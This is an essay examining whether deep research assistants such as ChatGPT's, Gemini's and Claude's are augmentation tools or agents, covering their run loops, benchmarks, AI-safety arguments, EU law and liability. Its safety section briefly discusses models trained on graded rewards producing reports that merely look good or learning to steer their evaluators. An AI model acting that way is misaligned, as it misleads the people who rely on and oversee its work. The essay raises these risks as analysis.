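# Deep research assistants: augmentation tools or autonomous agents?

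## What deep research assistants are and what the two labels mean

A deep research assistant is an AI product that takes one request, then works through many steps of searching and reading to write a cited report. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), which announced one such product, gives a typical request. Someone planning an iPhone translation app asks for iPhone and Android adoption rates, the share of people who want to learn another language, and the change in mobile penetration over ten years. They want a table of these figures for the ten largest developed and ten largest developing economies, and advice on which markets to target. GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary chat model at the time, replied that data limitations made this challenging and offered some insights instead. Deep research produced the table, with a row for each country and a column for each statistic, and detailed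 recommendations on entering the markets.

The same announcement shows part of the log of a run, meaning everything the assistant does between receiving a request and delivering the report. A researcher asks how glassy polymers take up mixtures of gases, and wants equations and only open-source information. The finished report included the equations, and OpenAI says it saved four hours. The log alternates between searches, visits to web pages and short notes. One note describes a paper from the publisher MDPI as "probably open access", and the model then opens the paper. The researcher set the rule about sources, but the model decided alone whether this paper met it. A long run contains many small decisions like this one, and they are the main reason to ask whether the product is still a tool.

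### From Gemini Deep Research to the products of late 2026

Google released Gemini Deep Research on 11 December 2024 to paying subscribers of Gemini, its AI assistant. It ran on the model Gemini 1.5 Pro. According to *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024), the assistant writes a multi-step plan, which the user revises or approves. The assistant then searches for a few minutes, using what it learns to start new searches.

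OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025 with a ChatGPT mode called "deep research". It used a version of OpenAI's o3 model trained to browse the web by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the successful attempts shape its later behaviour. A run took 5 to 30 minutes, and users could leave and get a notification when it finished. Because runs needed so much computing, OpenAI at first offered them only to Pro subscribers, up to 100 a month. By late April 2025, a lighter version allowed OpenAI to give free users five a month.

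Perplexity and xAI launched rival versions in February 2025, Microsoft announced one for its office software in March, and Anthropic added a Research mode to its assistant Claude in April. The systems improved quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions across more than 100 subjects, OpenAI's system scored 26.6% at launch, and Google's scored 46.4% in December 2025.

OpenAI's users have since gained more control over a run. At launch they could watch its steps in a sidebar. From February 2026 they could also interrupt it, add sources or restrict it to trusted sites, according to an update to OpenAI's announcement. In the same month the product moved from o3 and o4-mini to GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*. OpenAI's current help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, credits "the latest models" without naming any and describes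 a research plan that the user can edit before the search begins. Some time after 8 September 2026, OpenAI also brought deep research to ChatGPT Work and to its coding agent Codex, where a user can ask for a presentation or a spreadsheet instead of a document.

Google, meanwhile, made it possible for a program to send the request and collect the report, with nobody typing anything. Haas and Basu Mallick (2025) announced the change in *Build with Gemini Deep Research* in December 2025, when Google opened its agent, by then running on Gemini 3 Pro, to software developers. In April 2026 Google released two successors on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Deep Research for speed and Deep Research Max for thoroughness. Haas and Tadepalli (2026), in *Deep Research Max*, suggested a nightly job that has due diligence reports ready for a team of analysts by morning.

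Those two were still the versions Google offered developers in November 2026. In its developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, Google estimates about 80 search queries and $1 to $3 for a typical run, and up to about 160 queries and $3 to $7 for a demanding one on Max. It caps a run at 60 minutes and expects most to finish within 20. Ordinary users reach deep research through the Gemini app. According to Google's product page, *Gemini Deep Research*, the app version runs on Gemini 3 and can read a user's Gmail and Drive if the user chooses.

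### Augmentation and automation

Augmentation means using AI to strengthen a person's thinking or decisions while they keep doing the task. Automation means using AI to do all or part of the task for them. Both words describe how a product is used, so the same product can augment one person's work and automate another's.

The idea of augmentation is much older than the products. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the routine preparatory work. Licklider had logged his own working time and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, much of it finding information. That is close to the work people now give a deep research assistant. But Licklider wanted person and machine to work in close contact, with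 the machine taking part in the thinking as it happened, and they don't work that way when the user starts a run and leaves it to finish.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, defined augmentation as an increase in a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. On that view, who fetched the figures for the translation app matters less than whether reading the report helps the developer understand the market better and make a better choice.

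Which label fits also depends on what counts as the task. The run automates compiling the table, but if the task is choosing a market, the developer may still be doing it, now with more information. However, the request also covered recommendations, so the assistant has drafted part of that choice before the developer starts to think about it.

### Agency and autonomy

The word "agent" brings in two more properties, which writers often treat as one. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, separate them. Agency is the capacity to form an intention to act and to carry the action out. Autonomy is the extent to which a system is "designed to operate without user involvement". (They acknowledge that some people deny machines true intentions, and use "intention" loosely for whatever prompts an action.)

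Their example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. Its agency is low because it can do little beyond arithmetic and cannot, for instance, browse the web. But its autonomy is high if it runs continuously in the background of an application, working through large volumes of calculations without supervision. A second agent that has many tools but deliberately stops to ask its user for feedback has more agency than the calculator agent and less autonomy.

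Google's developer product has separate controls for autonomy and agency. One setting makes the agent return its plan for review before it starts work, which lowers its autonomy without changing its tools. Connecting the agent to a company's private data gives it more to act on, and so more agency, without changing how often anyone checks on it. This fits Feng and colleagues' main claim that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from how capable the system is. Their five-level scale of autonomy builds on this claim and runs from a user who operates the system to one who only observes.

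Under their definitions, fetching information from a website counts as an action, so a deep research assistant has some agency even if it can't change anything. Their definition of autonomy concerns how an assistant is designed, which can differ from how people use it. If a user approves every plan without reading it, the assistant still counts as less autonomous than one that never shows its plans, though the two runs might go exactly the same way.

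### What the makers call an agent

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that the term "agent" has no standard definition and that researchers have used it in different senses since the 1970s. They prefer to treat being an agent as a matter of degree along five dimensions, only one of which is autonomy. The programmer Simon Willison similarly complains in *Building effective agents* that people who talk about agents mostly assume everyone else shares their definition. The confusion also affects users. Lassiter and Bent cite work by Shome and colleagues in which some participants hesitated to give an agent a prompt at all because they could not tell how much it would do.

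Lassiter and Bent quote definitions of agents from two leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them as systems in which large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's definition focuses on sparing the user the task, while Anthropic's focuses on whether the model or the programmer decides the next step. Anthropic calls a system a "workflow" if programmers fixed its steps in advance.

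A system can fit one of these definitions better than the other. A program that always ran the same ten searches and pasted the results into a template would accomplish a task on someone's behalf, but Anthropic would call it a workflow. A model that chose its own searches but stopped after every few to ask the user what mattered would arguably fit Anthropic's wording better than OpenAI's. Deep research seems to fit both, since the model chooses each search based on what it has just read and can work while the user is away. That doesn't settle whether it is an augmentation tool, because augmentation is largely about what the person does with the result, which neither definition mentions.

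Companies' marketing, which is weak evidence about what a product is, describes these products both as autonomous agents and as tools that assist people. OpenAI introduced deep research as an agent "that can do work for you independently", and reported that experts said it automated hours of difficult manual investigation. In the same announcement, OpenAI described the result as a report with citations, for a person to check and use at work. Citron called Google's product an "agentic feature" and also a "personal AI research assistant" that does the hard work "under your supervision". Haas and Basu Mallick wrote that financial firms use the agent to automate the early stages of due diligence, and in the next sentence called it a "force multiplier" for investment teams.

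A person wrote the request about the translation app, and will read the table and decide where to launch, which is how people use tools. In between, for up to half an hour, a model chose what to search for, which pages to rely on and when it had enough information, and both companies' definitions would make that an agent's work. Which label fits depends on which facts should matter most: who sets the goal, how long the system runs without help, what it can change, whether a person checks the report against its sources, or whether the person takes part during the search.

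## From question to report: who decides what at each step

A run like the one for the translation app's developer typically follows this loop:

```
request = clarify(request)           # may ask the user
plan    = make_plan(request)         # the user may edit it
notes   = []

while budget_left() and not enough(notes, plan):
    query  = choose_query(plan, notes)
    pages  = choose_pages(search(query))
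    notes += judge(read(pages))
    plan   = revise(plan, notes)     # some designs skip this

report = write(plan, notes)
return add_citations(report, notes)
```

Each line stands for a decision, and a system doesn't need a separate program for each one. For instance, the agent in *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) picks one of five actions at every turn: write a plan, search, draft or revise the report, summarise its history, or deliver the final report and stop.

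### One run in order

Before the search begins, ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Deep research*, a helper model then combines the answers with the request into a longer prompt for the research model. OpenAI also gives developers sample instructions for building their own helper. Under these instructions, the helper must not invent user preferences, but it should ask for tables where they would help, and prefer official websites and original papers to aggregators and survey articles. The rewritten prompt can therefore contain preferences about sources that the user never expressed, and OpenAI describes no step at which the user reads it. If a developer calls the research model directly, the model starts on the original prompt without clarifying questions or rewriting.

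The translation request did not define mobile penetration. The model defined it as the share of people who own a smartphone, compared 2013 with 2023, and explained the measure in a note under the table.

ChatGPT next shows the user a research plan they can edit. Plan review is off by default in Google's developer product, and Anthropic's help page *Using Research on Claude* doesn't mention a plan for the user to review. Even an edited plan mainly sets the topics, because many searches depend on what earlier ones find and can't be planned in advance.

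OpenAI's launch announcement gives an example from a benchmark called GAIA. The task was to find a 2012 conference paper in the journal *Scientific Reports* that doesn't mention plasmons (ripples in the electrons of a metal), and to name the nano-compound it studies. The model started with guesses such as silver and graphene. It found a paper on plasmonic crystals, reached a page that seemed to block it, considered looking for a cached copy, and then identified four conference papers from that year. It linked them to a European materials science meeting, opened many pages about the meeting, and later widened its search terms. The published part of the log contains 19 searches and page visits, and OpenAI hid the rest to protect the benchmark's answer. No user could have approved these steps in advance, because the model only discovered the materials meeting halfway through.

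According to OpenAI, users can restrict a ChatGPT run to trusted sites or have it favour those sites while still searching the rest of the web. Within those limits, the model chooses the queries and the pages.

Users can also see much of this part of the run. ChatGPT keeps an activity history, and developers get a list of every search, page opened and search within a page. The reasons for these choices are harder to see. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the safety report for the launch version, users read a second model's summary of the research model's reasoning. Outside testers also found cases where the research model reasoned incorrectly about which tools it had. In Google's developer product, summaries of the reasoning are off by default, so a program may receive only the finished report.

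Judging a source includes deciding whether it answers the question. The developer wanted the percentage of people in each country who want to learn another language. The model found roughly that for Japan, where over half want to learn English. For Germany, France and Italy, it used a survey in which 86% of Europeans agreed that everyone should speak at least one foreign language. For Spain, it used the share of people who learned a foreign language at school, and for the United States, the share who regret losing a language they once knew. The model then rated interest in all six countries "High". Each cell describes its own figure, so a careful reader can spot the substitutions, but readers may use the ratings to compare countries, which the figures don't support.

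The developer could have made this decision before the run. Google advises users to state in the prompt how to handle missing data, for example by telling the agent to report a figure as unavailable instead of estimating it. Without such a rule, the model decides what counts as close enough.

The company that builds the product also influences these judgements. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes Anthropic's account of building Claude's Research feature. Human testers noticed that early versions consistently chose content farms, sites that mass-produce pages to rank well in search engines, over lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs. Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the prompts, which helped. Users of the earlier versions would have had to notice the pattern themselves from the citations.

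A long run can also produce more text than a model can hold at once. When the agent in *SFR-DeepResearch* (2025) exceeds its memory limit, it must use a clean-up tool to keep only the information it selects as important. This selection affects the report as much as the choice of pages does, but readers wouldn't see it in a list of searches.

The system may change its plan as the notes build up, and a ChatGPT user may interrupt to change it too. The system usually decides when to stop. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, the June 2025 post that Willison quotes, a lead model looks at the findings and decides whether it needs more. OpenAI lets developers cap the number of tool calls, such as searches, and recommends this as the main way to control cost and waiting time. But OpenAI reported at launch that the model did better the more it browsed, so a cap can also make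 the report worse.

When writing the report, the model decides what to include and how strongly to state it. In the translation report, it ranked Japan, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia highest and called China and Russia less feasible. The developer could read the reasons given in the report for that ranking, but would have had to go back through the pages the model visited to find the evidence it left out.

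The system then chooses which passage supports which sentence. OpenAI trained its model to cite specific sentences or passages. Anthropic gives the finished report and the source documents to a separate agent, which finds where citations belong. Because that agent adds citations after the report is written, a citation doesn't prove that the system relied on the passage when writing. With either company's system, the user's main chance to catch a citation error is to open the link.

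| Decision | Who makes it | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| What the request means | The user, if the system asks; otherwise the system | The questions, but not necessarily the rewritten prompt |
| Which topics to cover | The system drafts the plan; some products let the user edit it | The plan, where the product shows it |
| What to search for | The system, within any limits on sites | The searches, if the product keeps a log |
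| Which pages to open | The system | The pages, if the product keeps a log |
| Which sources to trust, and for what | The system, following its training and the company's prompts | The cited sources and some summarised reasons |
| What to keep in memory | The system | Usually nothing |
| Whether to change the plan | The system, or a user who interrupts | Live progress, in some products |
| When to stop | The system, under a limit from the company or developer | That it stopped, but often not why |
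| What to write | The system, in the format the user asked for | What the report includes, but not what it leaves out |
| Which passage to cite | The system | The citation, and the page behind it |

The user has most influence over the first two rows and can check the last one. The rows between them depend heavily on how the company built and trained the system.

### One model trained to search

The launch version of OpenAI's deep research left nearly all the decisions in the loop to one model. OpenAI created new browsing tasks to train that model with reinforcement learning. Some tasks had a known answer that a program could check, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric listing what a good response should contain. Another model graded each response against the answer or the rubric.

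Training made the model more likely to go back and try a different search when doing so led to better grades, so nobody had to write a rule for when to abandon a line of search. The people who wrote the tasks and rubrics therefore influenced every later run, even though they didn't take part in it.

In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues report that a single practice attempt in such training often takes hundreds of searches, which is slow and expensive on the live web. They built closed collections of web pages for the model to search instead, which cut the cost of searching during training from $4,548 to $17.52 and the average wait per attempt from 186 seconds to 0.8. Models trained this way did as well on the live web as models trained on it.

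Chen and colleagues also found that a model trained with a worse search engine searched more persistently and scored higher on the live web. The point at which a system decides it has enough information may therefore depend on how hard searching was during training.

### A lead model with subagents

Anthropic divides the work among several copies of a model. The lead model receives the question, plans an approach and saves the plan to a separate memory, because its working memory cuts off after 200,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). It then creates subagents, which are other copies that each research part of the question. They search at the same time, each with its own working memory, and send back condensed findings. The lead model can then write the report, change its strategy or create more subagents.

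Anthropic found that a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2% on its internal research test. One question asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team of agents split up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent ran its searches one at a time and failed. Questions like this are easy to divide, so the result may not carry over to questions where each finding changes what to ask next.

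To get the extra performance, Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. Newer models seem to gain less from using multiple agents on the same test. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, a leaderboard of published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 84.3% alone and 88.5% as a multi-agent system.

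When a system uses subagents, they judge some of the sources, one step further from the user. The lead model works from what they send back, so if a subagent dismisses a good source, that source may never reach the lead model. According to Willison, Anthropic found that the lead model needs to give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. Early versions sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question.

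### Separate planners, researchers and editors

In *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), Meituan's LongCat Team describes a more rigidly structured system. Three planners each search briefly and propose a plan. A "judge" merges the proposals, a "critic" looks for gaps and a "reviser" fills them. All of these are language models. The plan gives each section's scope, the questions it must answer and some sources to start from. Researchers then work on the sections in parallel, and each one writes up its findings with citations. A program joins the sections. One editor reads the whole draft and decides what to change, and other editors carry out the changes section by section.

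In one recorded run, a user asked for a review of methods for managing investment portfolios. The merged plan had 19 subsections but omitted a paper called "Deep Portfolio Theory". The critic identified the omission, the reviser added the paper, and the final report discussed it. The report still lacked other content the benchmark required. The editors also left in a cross-reference to "S1.5", which matched no heading in the finished report.

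The LongCat team tested which parts of this structure help, using DeepResearch Bench II, which checks reports for facts and inferences taken from expert-written articles. On a subset of its questions, the full system scored 48.7. The score fell to 44.7 with a single planner and a reviser, and to 45.6 with one researcher for the whole report. Removing the editors barely changed it, to 48.6. In a separate test, an extra round of criticism made the plans more complete, but the finished reports scored slightly lower.

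The structure also affected the score more than upgrading the model did. The older LongCat model scored 33.1 on the full benchmark with a simple search-then-write loop and 48.7 with the new structure. Replacing it with the newer model added only 2.7 points.

LongCat's stages always run in the same order, so the system is a workflow in Anthropic's sense. Within a section, however, the researcher chooses its own searches, as an agent would. The plan can change only during the planning stage, so if one researcher's searches show that the user's question rests on a mistake, the other sections still go ahead as assigned. In the same situation, Anthropic's lead model could change its strategy, and OpenAI's model could change direction at its next step.

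A fixed plan is less flexible, but it helps a reader predict what the report will cover. If a system can replan, a user may approve one plan and get a report on somewhat different questions. The LongCat team describes no step where a user approves the plan, so its system could offer the predictability of a fixed plan but doesn't appear to use it.

### What the benchmark scores measure

BrowseComp tests whether a system can find hard-to-find facts, and scores have become very high. In October 2026, Steel.dev ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first with 92.2%. Steel.dev also cited a table with Sol at 90.4% and Claude Opus 5 at 90.8%, so the order at the top is uncertain. A high score shows that a system can search persistently, but it is little evidence that the system can write a balanced report.

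Two other benchmarks grade whole reports. DeepResearch Bench has 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. A model compares each report with a reference report on how comprehensive, insightful and readable it is and how well it follows instructions. A score of 50 means that the two are equally good. DeepResearch Bench II has 132 tasks and checks reports against 9,430 specific points, so its score is roughly the percentage of those points that a report gets right. The LongCat team ran both tests in 2026 on its own system and three commercial products, with GPT-5.5 as the judge:

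| System | Model | DeepResearch Bench | DeepResearch Bench II |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat | LongCat | 55.25 | 51.35 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.95 | 47.16 |
| Claude | Claude Opus 5 | 53.43 | 48.18 |
| Gemini | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 50.21 | 46.72 |

LongCat's lead on the first benchmark is tiny, and its developers ran the comparison. They don't claim the differences are statistically significant, and ChatGPT scored slightly higher on another test of their own. Gemini's score is odd, because the reference reports came from Google's own deep research product in April 2025. Either Google's product had barely improved with this model, or the test doesn't detect the improvement. On the second benchmark, even the best system missed nearly half of what the experts' articles contained, although these systems can find almost any single obscure fact.

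Benchmark scores measure the report, not how a system divides the work with its user. Each system received only the original task prompt, so the scores don't show what a user could add by correcting the plan or ruling out a bad source halfway through. ChatGPT and LongCat scored within 0.3 points of each other on DeepResearch Bench, even though ChatGPT lets its user edit the plan and interrupt the search, while the LongCat team describes no way to do either.

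## What the label is needed for: safety strategy, law and responsibility at work

Which label fits depends first on why someone needs one. AI safety researchers use the distinction to argue about which kinds of AI people should build first, so they care about what drives a system's choices and what it could do besides answer. A European regulator mainly wants to know what people will use the report for and whether someone can overrule it. An employer needs to know who is responsible for a wrong figure. These concerns can lead to different labels for the same run, so a label chosen for one purpose may mislead if reused for another.

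### Tool AI and the pressure to turn it into an agent

The safety argument for favouring augmentation is that when an AI system only informs people, someone can reject its bad ideas before they do any harm, whereas an agent may already have acted on them. Supporters of this view want powerful advisory systems first, partly because those systems could then help researchers make agents safe.

An early version came from Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity that worked on the risks of advanced AI. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to use or ignore. Tools and agents share a first step in this account and differ in what follows:

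```
both:    using data D, find the action A that scores highest on P
tool:    explain A, its likely effects and the alternatives to the user
agent:   carry out A
```

For the translation app, P might be expected sales and A might be a launch in Japan. Deep research recommended markets and gave its reasons, as a tool would. An agent would also have set up the launch.

Karnofsky's definition is hard to apply here because his tool takes its data, D, as fixed, whereas a deep research assistant spends most of its run collecting data. Critics had already objected that collecting data is something agents do, and that it could be dangerous. Karnofsky replied that a tool might have a few safe, simple actions for collecting data, chosen in advance, such as using Google's API (a way for programs to send requests to Google). If these weren't enough, the tool should explain what data it needed and why.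 Developers could stop requiring human review of these proposals once tests had shown that this worked.

By this definition, a deep research assistant that can only search, read and calculate is probably a tool. The launch version of ChatGPT's deep research could also run Python code for calculations and graphs, but OpenAI confined the code to a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems. The fit is imperfect because Karnofsky wanted tools to show their reasoning openly, and users of deep research see only a summary. He also saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery from a tool, because it has no overall score to maximise, but reinforcement learning pushed OpenAI's model towards high grades, which could favour reports that merely look good to a grader. A connector that let the assistant change files or accounts would take it outside the definition.

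In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute preferred to call such systems "planning Oracles". That name arguably suits the translation report's recommendations better than "tool" does, because the model had compared courses of action before the developer read anything.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools of this kind won't stay tools. Branwen's definition is stricter than Karnofsky's. A tool AI does pure computation in support of people, while an agent AI acts on its own and learns through reinforcement learning. Deep research is an agent by this definition because it learned to search through reinforcement learning, and each time it selects a page to open, it takes an action that affects the information it has next.

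Less obviously, Branwen argues that agency makes a system better at finding answers as well as acting on them. Some data is much more useful than other data, so a system that can choose what to look at next learns more from the same effort. For instance, an image classifier that can search Google Images for the most informative pictures should beat one that receives pictures at random. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose to only answer, so the best agent should never do worse than the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

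Deep research is some evidence for this. GPT-4o failed to fill in the translation table, and a model that chose its own searches succeeded, though it was also a stronger model. But the argument only supports letting the assistant choose what it reads, because the report wouldn't become more accurate if the assistant could also launch the app.

Branwen's economic argument gives a reason to let the assistant act. People are slow, so they become the bottleneck once the rest of a process is fast. Suppose an assistant takes 20 minutes to produce a report and a person takes 40 minutes to check it. Producing the report instantly would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast, while skipping the check would make it three times as fast.

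Branwen also expects people to check less as they come to trust a system. In advanced chess, where humans team up with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later the programs did most of the playing, and the humans helped by choosing among their suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. This is a serious problem for the safety argument, which relies on a person to notice and reject bad ideas. The problem may also be harder to spot outside chess. Chess players could tell from their results that the human was no longer helping, but a company that launches an app in one country rarely learns how launching in another would have gone.

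OpenAI's products partly support Branwen's prediction. In 2025 the company combined deep research with Operator, its agent for using websites, to make ChatGPT agent. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, an interview with the developers, the new system had a virtual computer with two kinds of browser, a terminal, and connections to other software. But OpenAI still offers deep research separately, so the market hasn't eliminated the version designed to report back.

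### Bounded services and Scientist AI

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defines services as tasks performed for a client. He says they typically "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A translation system, for example, might know more history and chemistry than any human, but it would still only turn one text into another and then stop. Drexler also lists internet search among existing AI services.

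A deep research run fits this definition. It has a client, a deliverable and, in Google's developer product, a time limit. Training the system by reinforcement learning doesn't disqualify it. Drexler points out that rewards shape a system's behaviour during training but play no part when the finished system is used, so a system trained on rewards needn't seek them. Agents with bounded tasks can also be services. Drexler contrasts services with systems that pursue open-ended goals, which would benefit from gathering resources or keeping themselves running.

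Drexler's later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, applies the idea to large projects. In this arrangement, competing models propose plans, people choose a plan with advice from other AI systems, and specialised systems carry out bounded tasks. LongCat's three planners and its critic resemble part of this arrangement, except that no person chooses the plan.

Drexler accepts that developers could combine services into something that behaves like an agent. For example, one program could request a research report every night and another could buy shares based on it. Each program does a bounded job, but together they trade without anyone making a decision. Someone who classified only the research assistant would miss this.

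Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants a system with much less agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe three "pillars" of agency, each a matter of degree: intelligence, goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and affordances (the range of actions open to the system). They argue that the dangers they describe require all three. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and it would do nothing except calculate the probability that a given answer to a question is true.

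To calculate this, it would weigh many possible theories, favouring those that explain the data well and are short. In a standard form, the rule is:

```
P(theory | data)  ∝  P(data | theory) × 2^(−length of theory in bits)
```

A theory that takes ten more bits to state than another starts out about a thousand times less likely, so it needs correspondingly better evidence. The system would keep considering several theories when the data don't distinguish between them, which should make it less overconfident.

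*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds two requirements for training the predictor. The training data must separate the fact that someone made a claim from the claim itself, and training must never reward the predictor for the consequences of its answers.

Separating claims from facts could have helped with the translation report. OpenAI's model used Europeans' survey answers about whether everyone should speak a foreign language as a measure of how many want to learn one. A Scientist AI would treat the survey as a record of what people said, and would have to estimate separately the probability that, say, most Germans want to learn another language.

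Today's deep research assistants don't qualify as Scientist AIs. They choose actions and make recommendations, and their models first learned by imitating human text, which Bengio's group considers a source of unwanted goals. OpenAI then added reinforcement learning on practice tasks. The grades didn't depend on what users later did with the reports, so the training didn't directly reward the model for influencing users' decisions. But another model did the grading, and the 2026 paper warns that rewarding a system for pleasing its evaluators can teach it to steer them.

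A company could still build a deep research assistant around a Scientist AI. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes how separate code that people can audit would handle searches and other tool use. A guardrail would withhold any answer it rated too risky. The paper's mathematical safety argument covers only the predictor and rests on assumptions that LawZero has proposed experiments to test. It doesn't cover larger agents built on top of the predictor, which would include this assistant. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or isolated honest mistakes, and honest mistakes are the problem the assistant's readers are most likely to encounter.

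Bengio has also moved toward building agents. In an April 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that the earlier focus on non-agentic AI could have been communicated better, and that the next step after guardrails is an agent with similar safety guarantees. The agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal safely. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, noted that critics had seen the ease of turning the predictor into an agent as a weakness. Bengio hopes to preserve the predictor's honesty in the agent, partly by having it reject questions when it judges its own answer unreliable.

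A deep research assistant is clearly a service in Drexler's terms, probably a tool in Karnofsky's, and an agent in Branwen's. It fails Bengio's test. Much of the disagreement is about whether choosing what to read counts as acting, and whether training on rewards matters once training is over.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system, "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions. Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on this definition, a system can be autonomous enough to qualify even if a person types in every input, as long as nobody controls or exactly specifies the output. Deep research assistants meet this condition, as do ordinary chatbots, so calling the product a tool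 doesn't take it outside the Act.

The heavier duties depend mainly on the intended use. Evaluating job candidates and helping a judge research facts and law are both high-risk uses. The Act makes an exception for systems that only do preparatory work and pose no significant risk, which seems to describe much research, but the exception never applies if the system profiles people. A report that compares five job applicants using their online records would therefore probably count as high-risk, while the translation report would not. An employer that uses a general-purpose assistant for a high-risk purpose its maker didn't intend can also take on the maker's legal duties.

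Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design should also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. A more autonomous system needs stronger oversight, but its legal class doesn't change. Another article requires employers and other deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A recruiter who received a finished report and had no time to open its sources would struggle to provide that oversight, however the vendor described the product.

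The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties in areas such as hiring. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a company planning such a use should check the current consolidated text for the date.

Human review also matters for some reports that aren't high-risk. Under Article 50, which applies from August 2026, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. The organisation is exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

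European data protection law deals more directly with who made a decision. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a German company that calculated credit scores and passed them to lenders. The lender made the final decision, but the court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. A deep research report that rated loan applicants might raise the same issue, even if a bank employee signed off on every decision.

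Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet of The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, argue in *Ahead of the Curve* (2025) that the AI Act covers agents even though its drafters didn't design it with agents in mind.

In January 2026, Singapore's government published a voluntary framework, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It covers systems that plan over several steps and act on people's behalf, and it highlights the added risk when they can reach sensitive data or change things, for instance by updating a customer database or making a payment. A deep research assistant plans over several steps, so it arguably falls within the framework, but one that only reads public web pages would raise few of these concerns. Under the EU Act, however, the same assistant could be high-risk because of who its report is about.

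### Who answers for a wrong report

Whichever label an organisation chooses, the assistant can't be held responsible. In the common law of agency, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. After the chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a passenger wrong information about fares, the airline suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and held the airline liable.

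English judges have compared AI research both to using a tool and to delegating work. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court dealt with two cases in which lawyers had cited judgments that didn't exist. In one, the client had done the research with the help of AI, the solicitor relied on it without checking, and 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The court said that lawyers who rely on AI research have a duty to check it against authoritative sources, and compared this to their responsibility when they rely on a trainee's work or an internet search. So a lawyer who signs a document has the same duty to check the research whether the AI is called a tool or an agent.

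The maker usually carries little of the risk. OpenAI's terms of use make users responsible for checking whether output is accurate. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it doesn't cover purely financial losses. If a wrong figure led the developer to launch the translation app in the wrong country, the directive wouldn't cover the money lost.

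The label can matter more inside an organisation. People generally expect the user of a tool to answer for the result, so an analyst who asks for a table and pastes it into a presentation is responsible for the figures. Someone who delegates work also answers for whether the task was suitable, the instructions were clear and anyone reviewed the result. A client may not care how responsibility is divided internally. Deloitte, for example, had to refund part of its fee for an Australian government report that contained AI-generated errors.

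The two approaches differ in a case Google suggests, a nightly job that prepares due diligence reports. The manager who sets up the job may never read the reports, and the analysts who receive them didn't ask for them. If the firm treats the assistant as a tool, the analysts answer for any errors. If it treats the assistant as a delegate, the manager has to name a reviewer and give that person time to check the reports. Treating it as a delegate seems better here, because the manager decides how many reports arrive each morning and how long the analysts have to read them.

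## Scales of autonomy and where they place the same product

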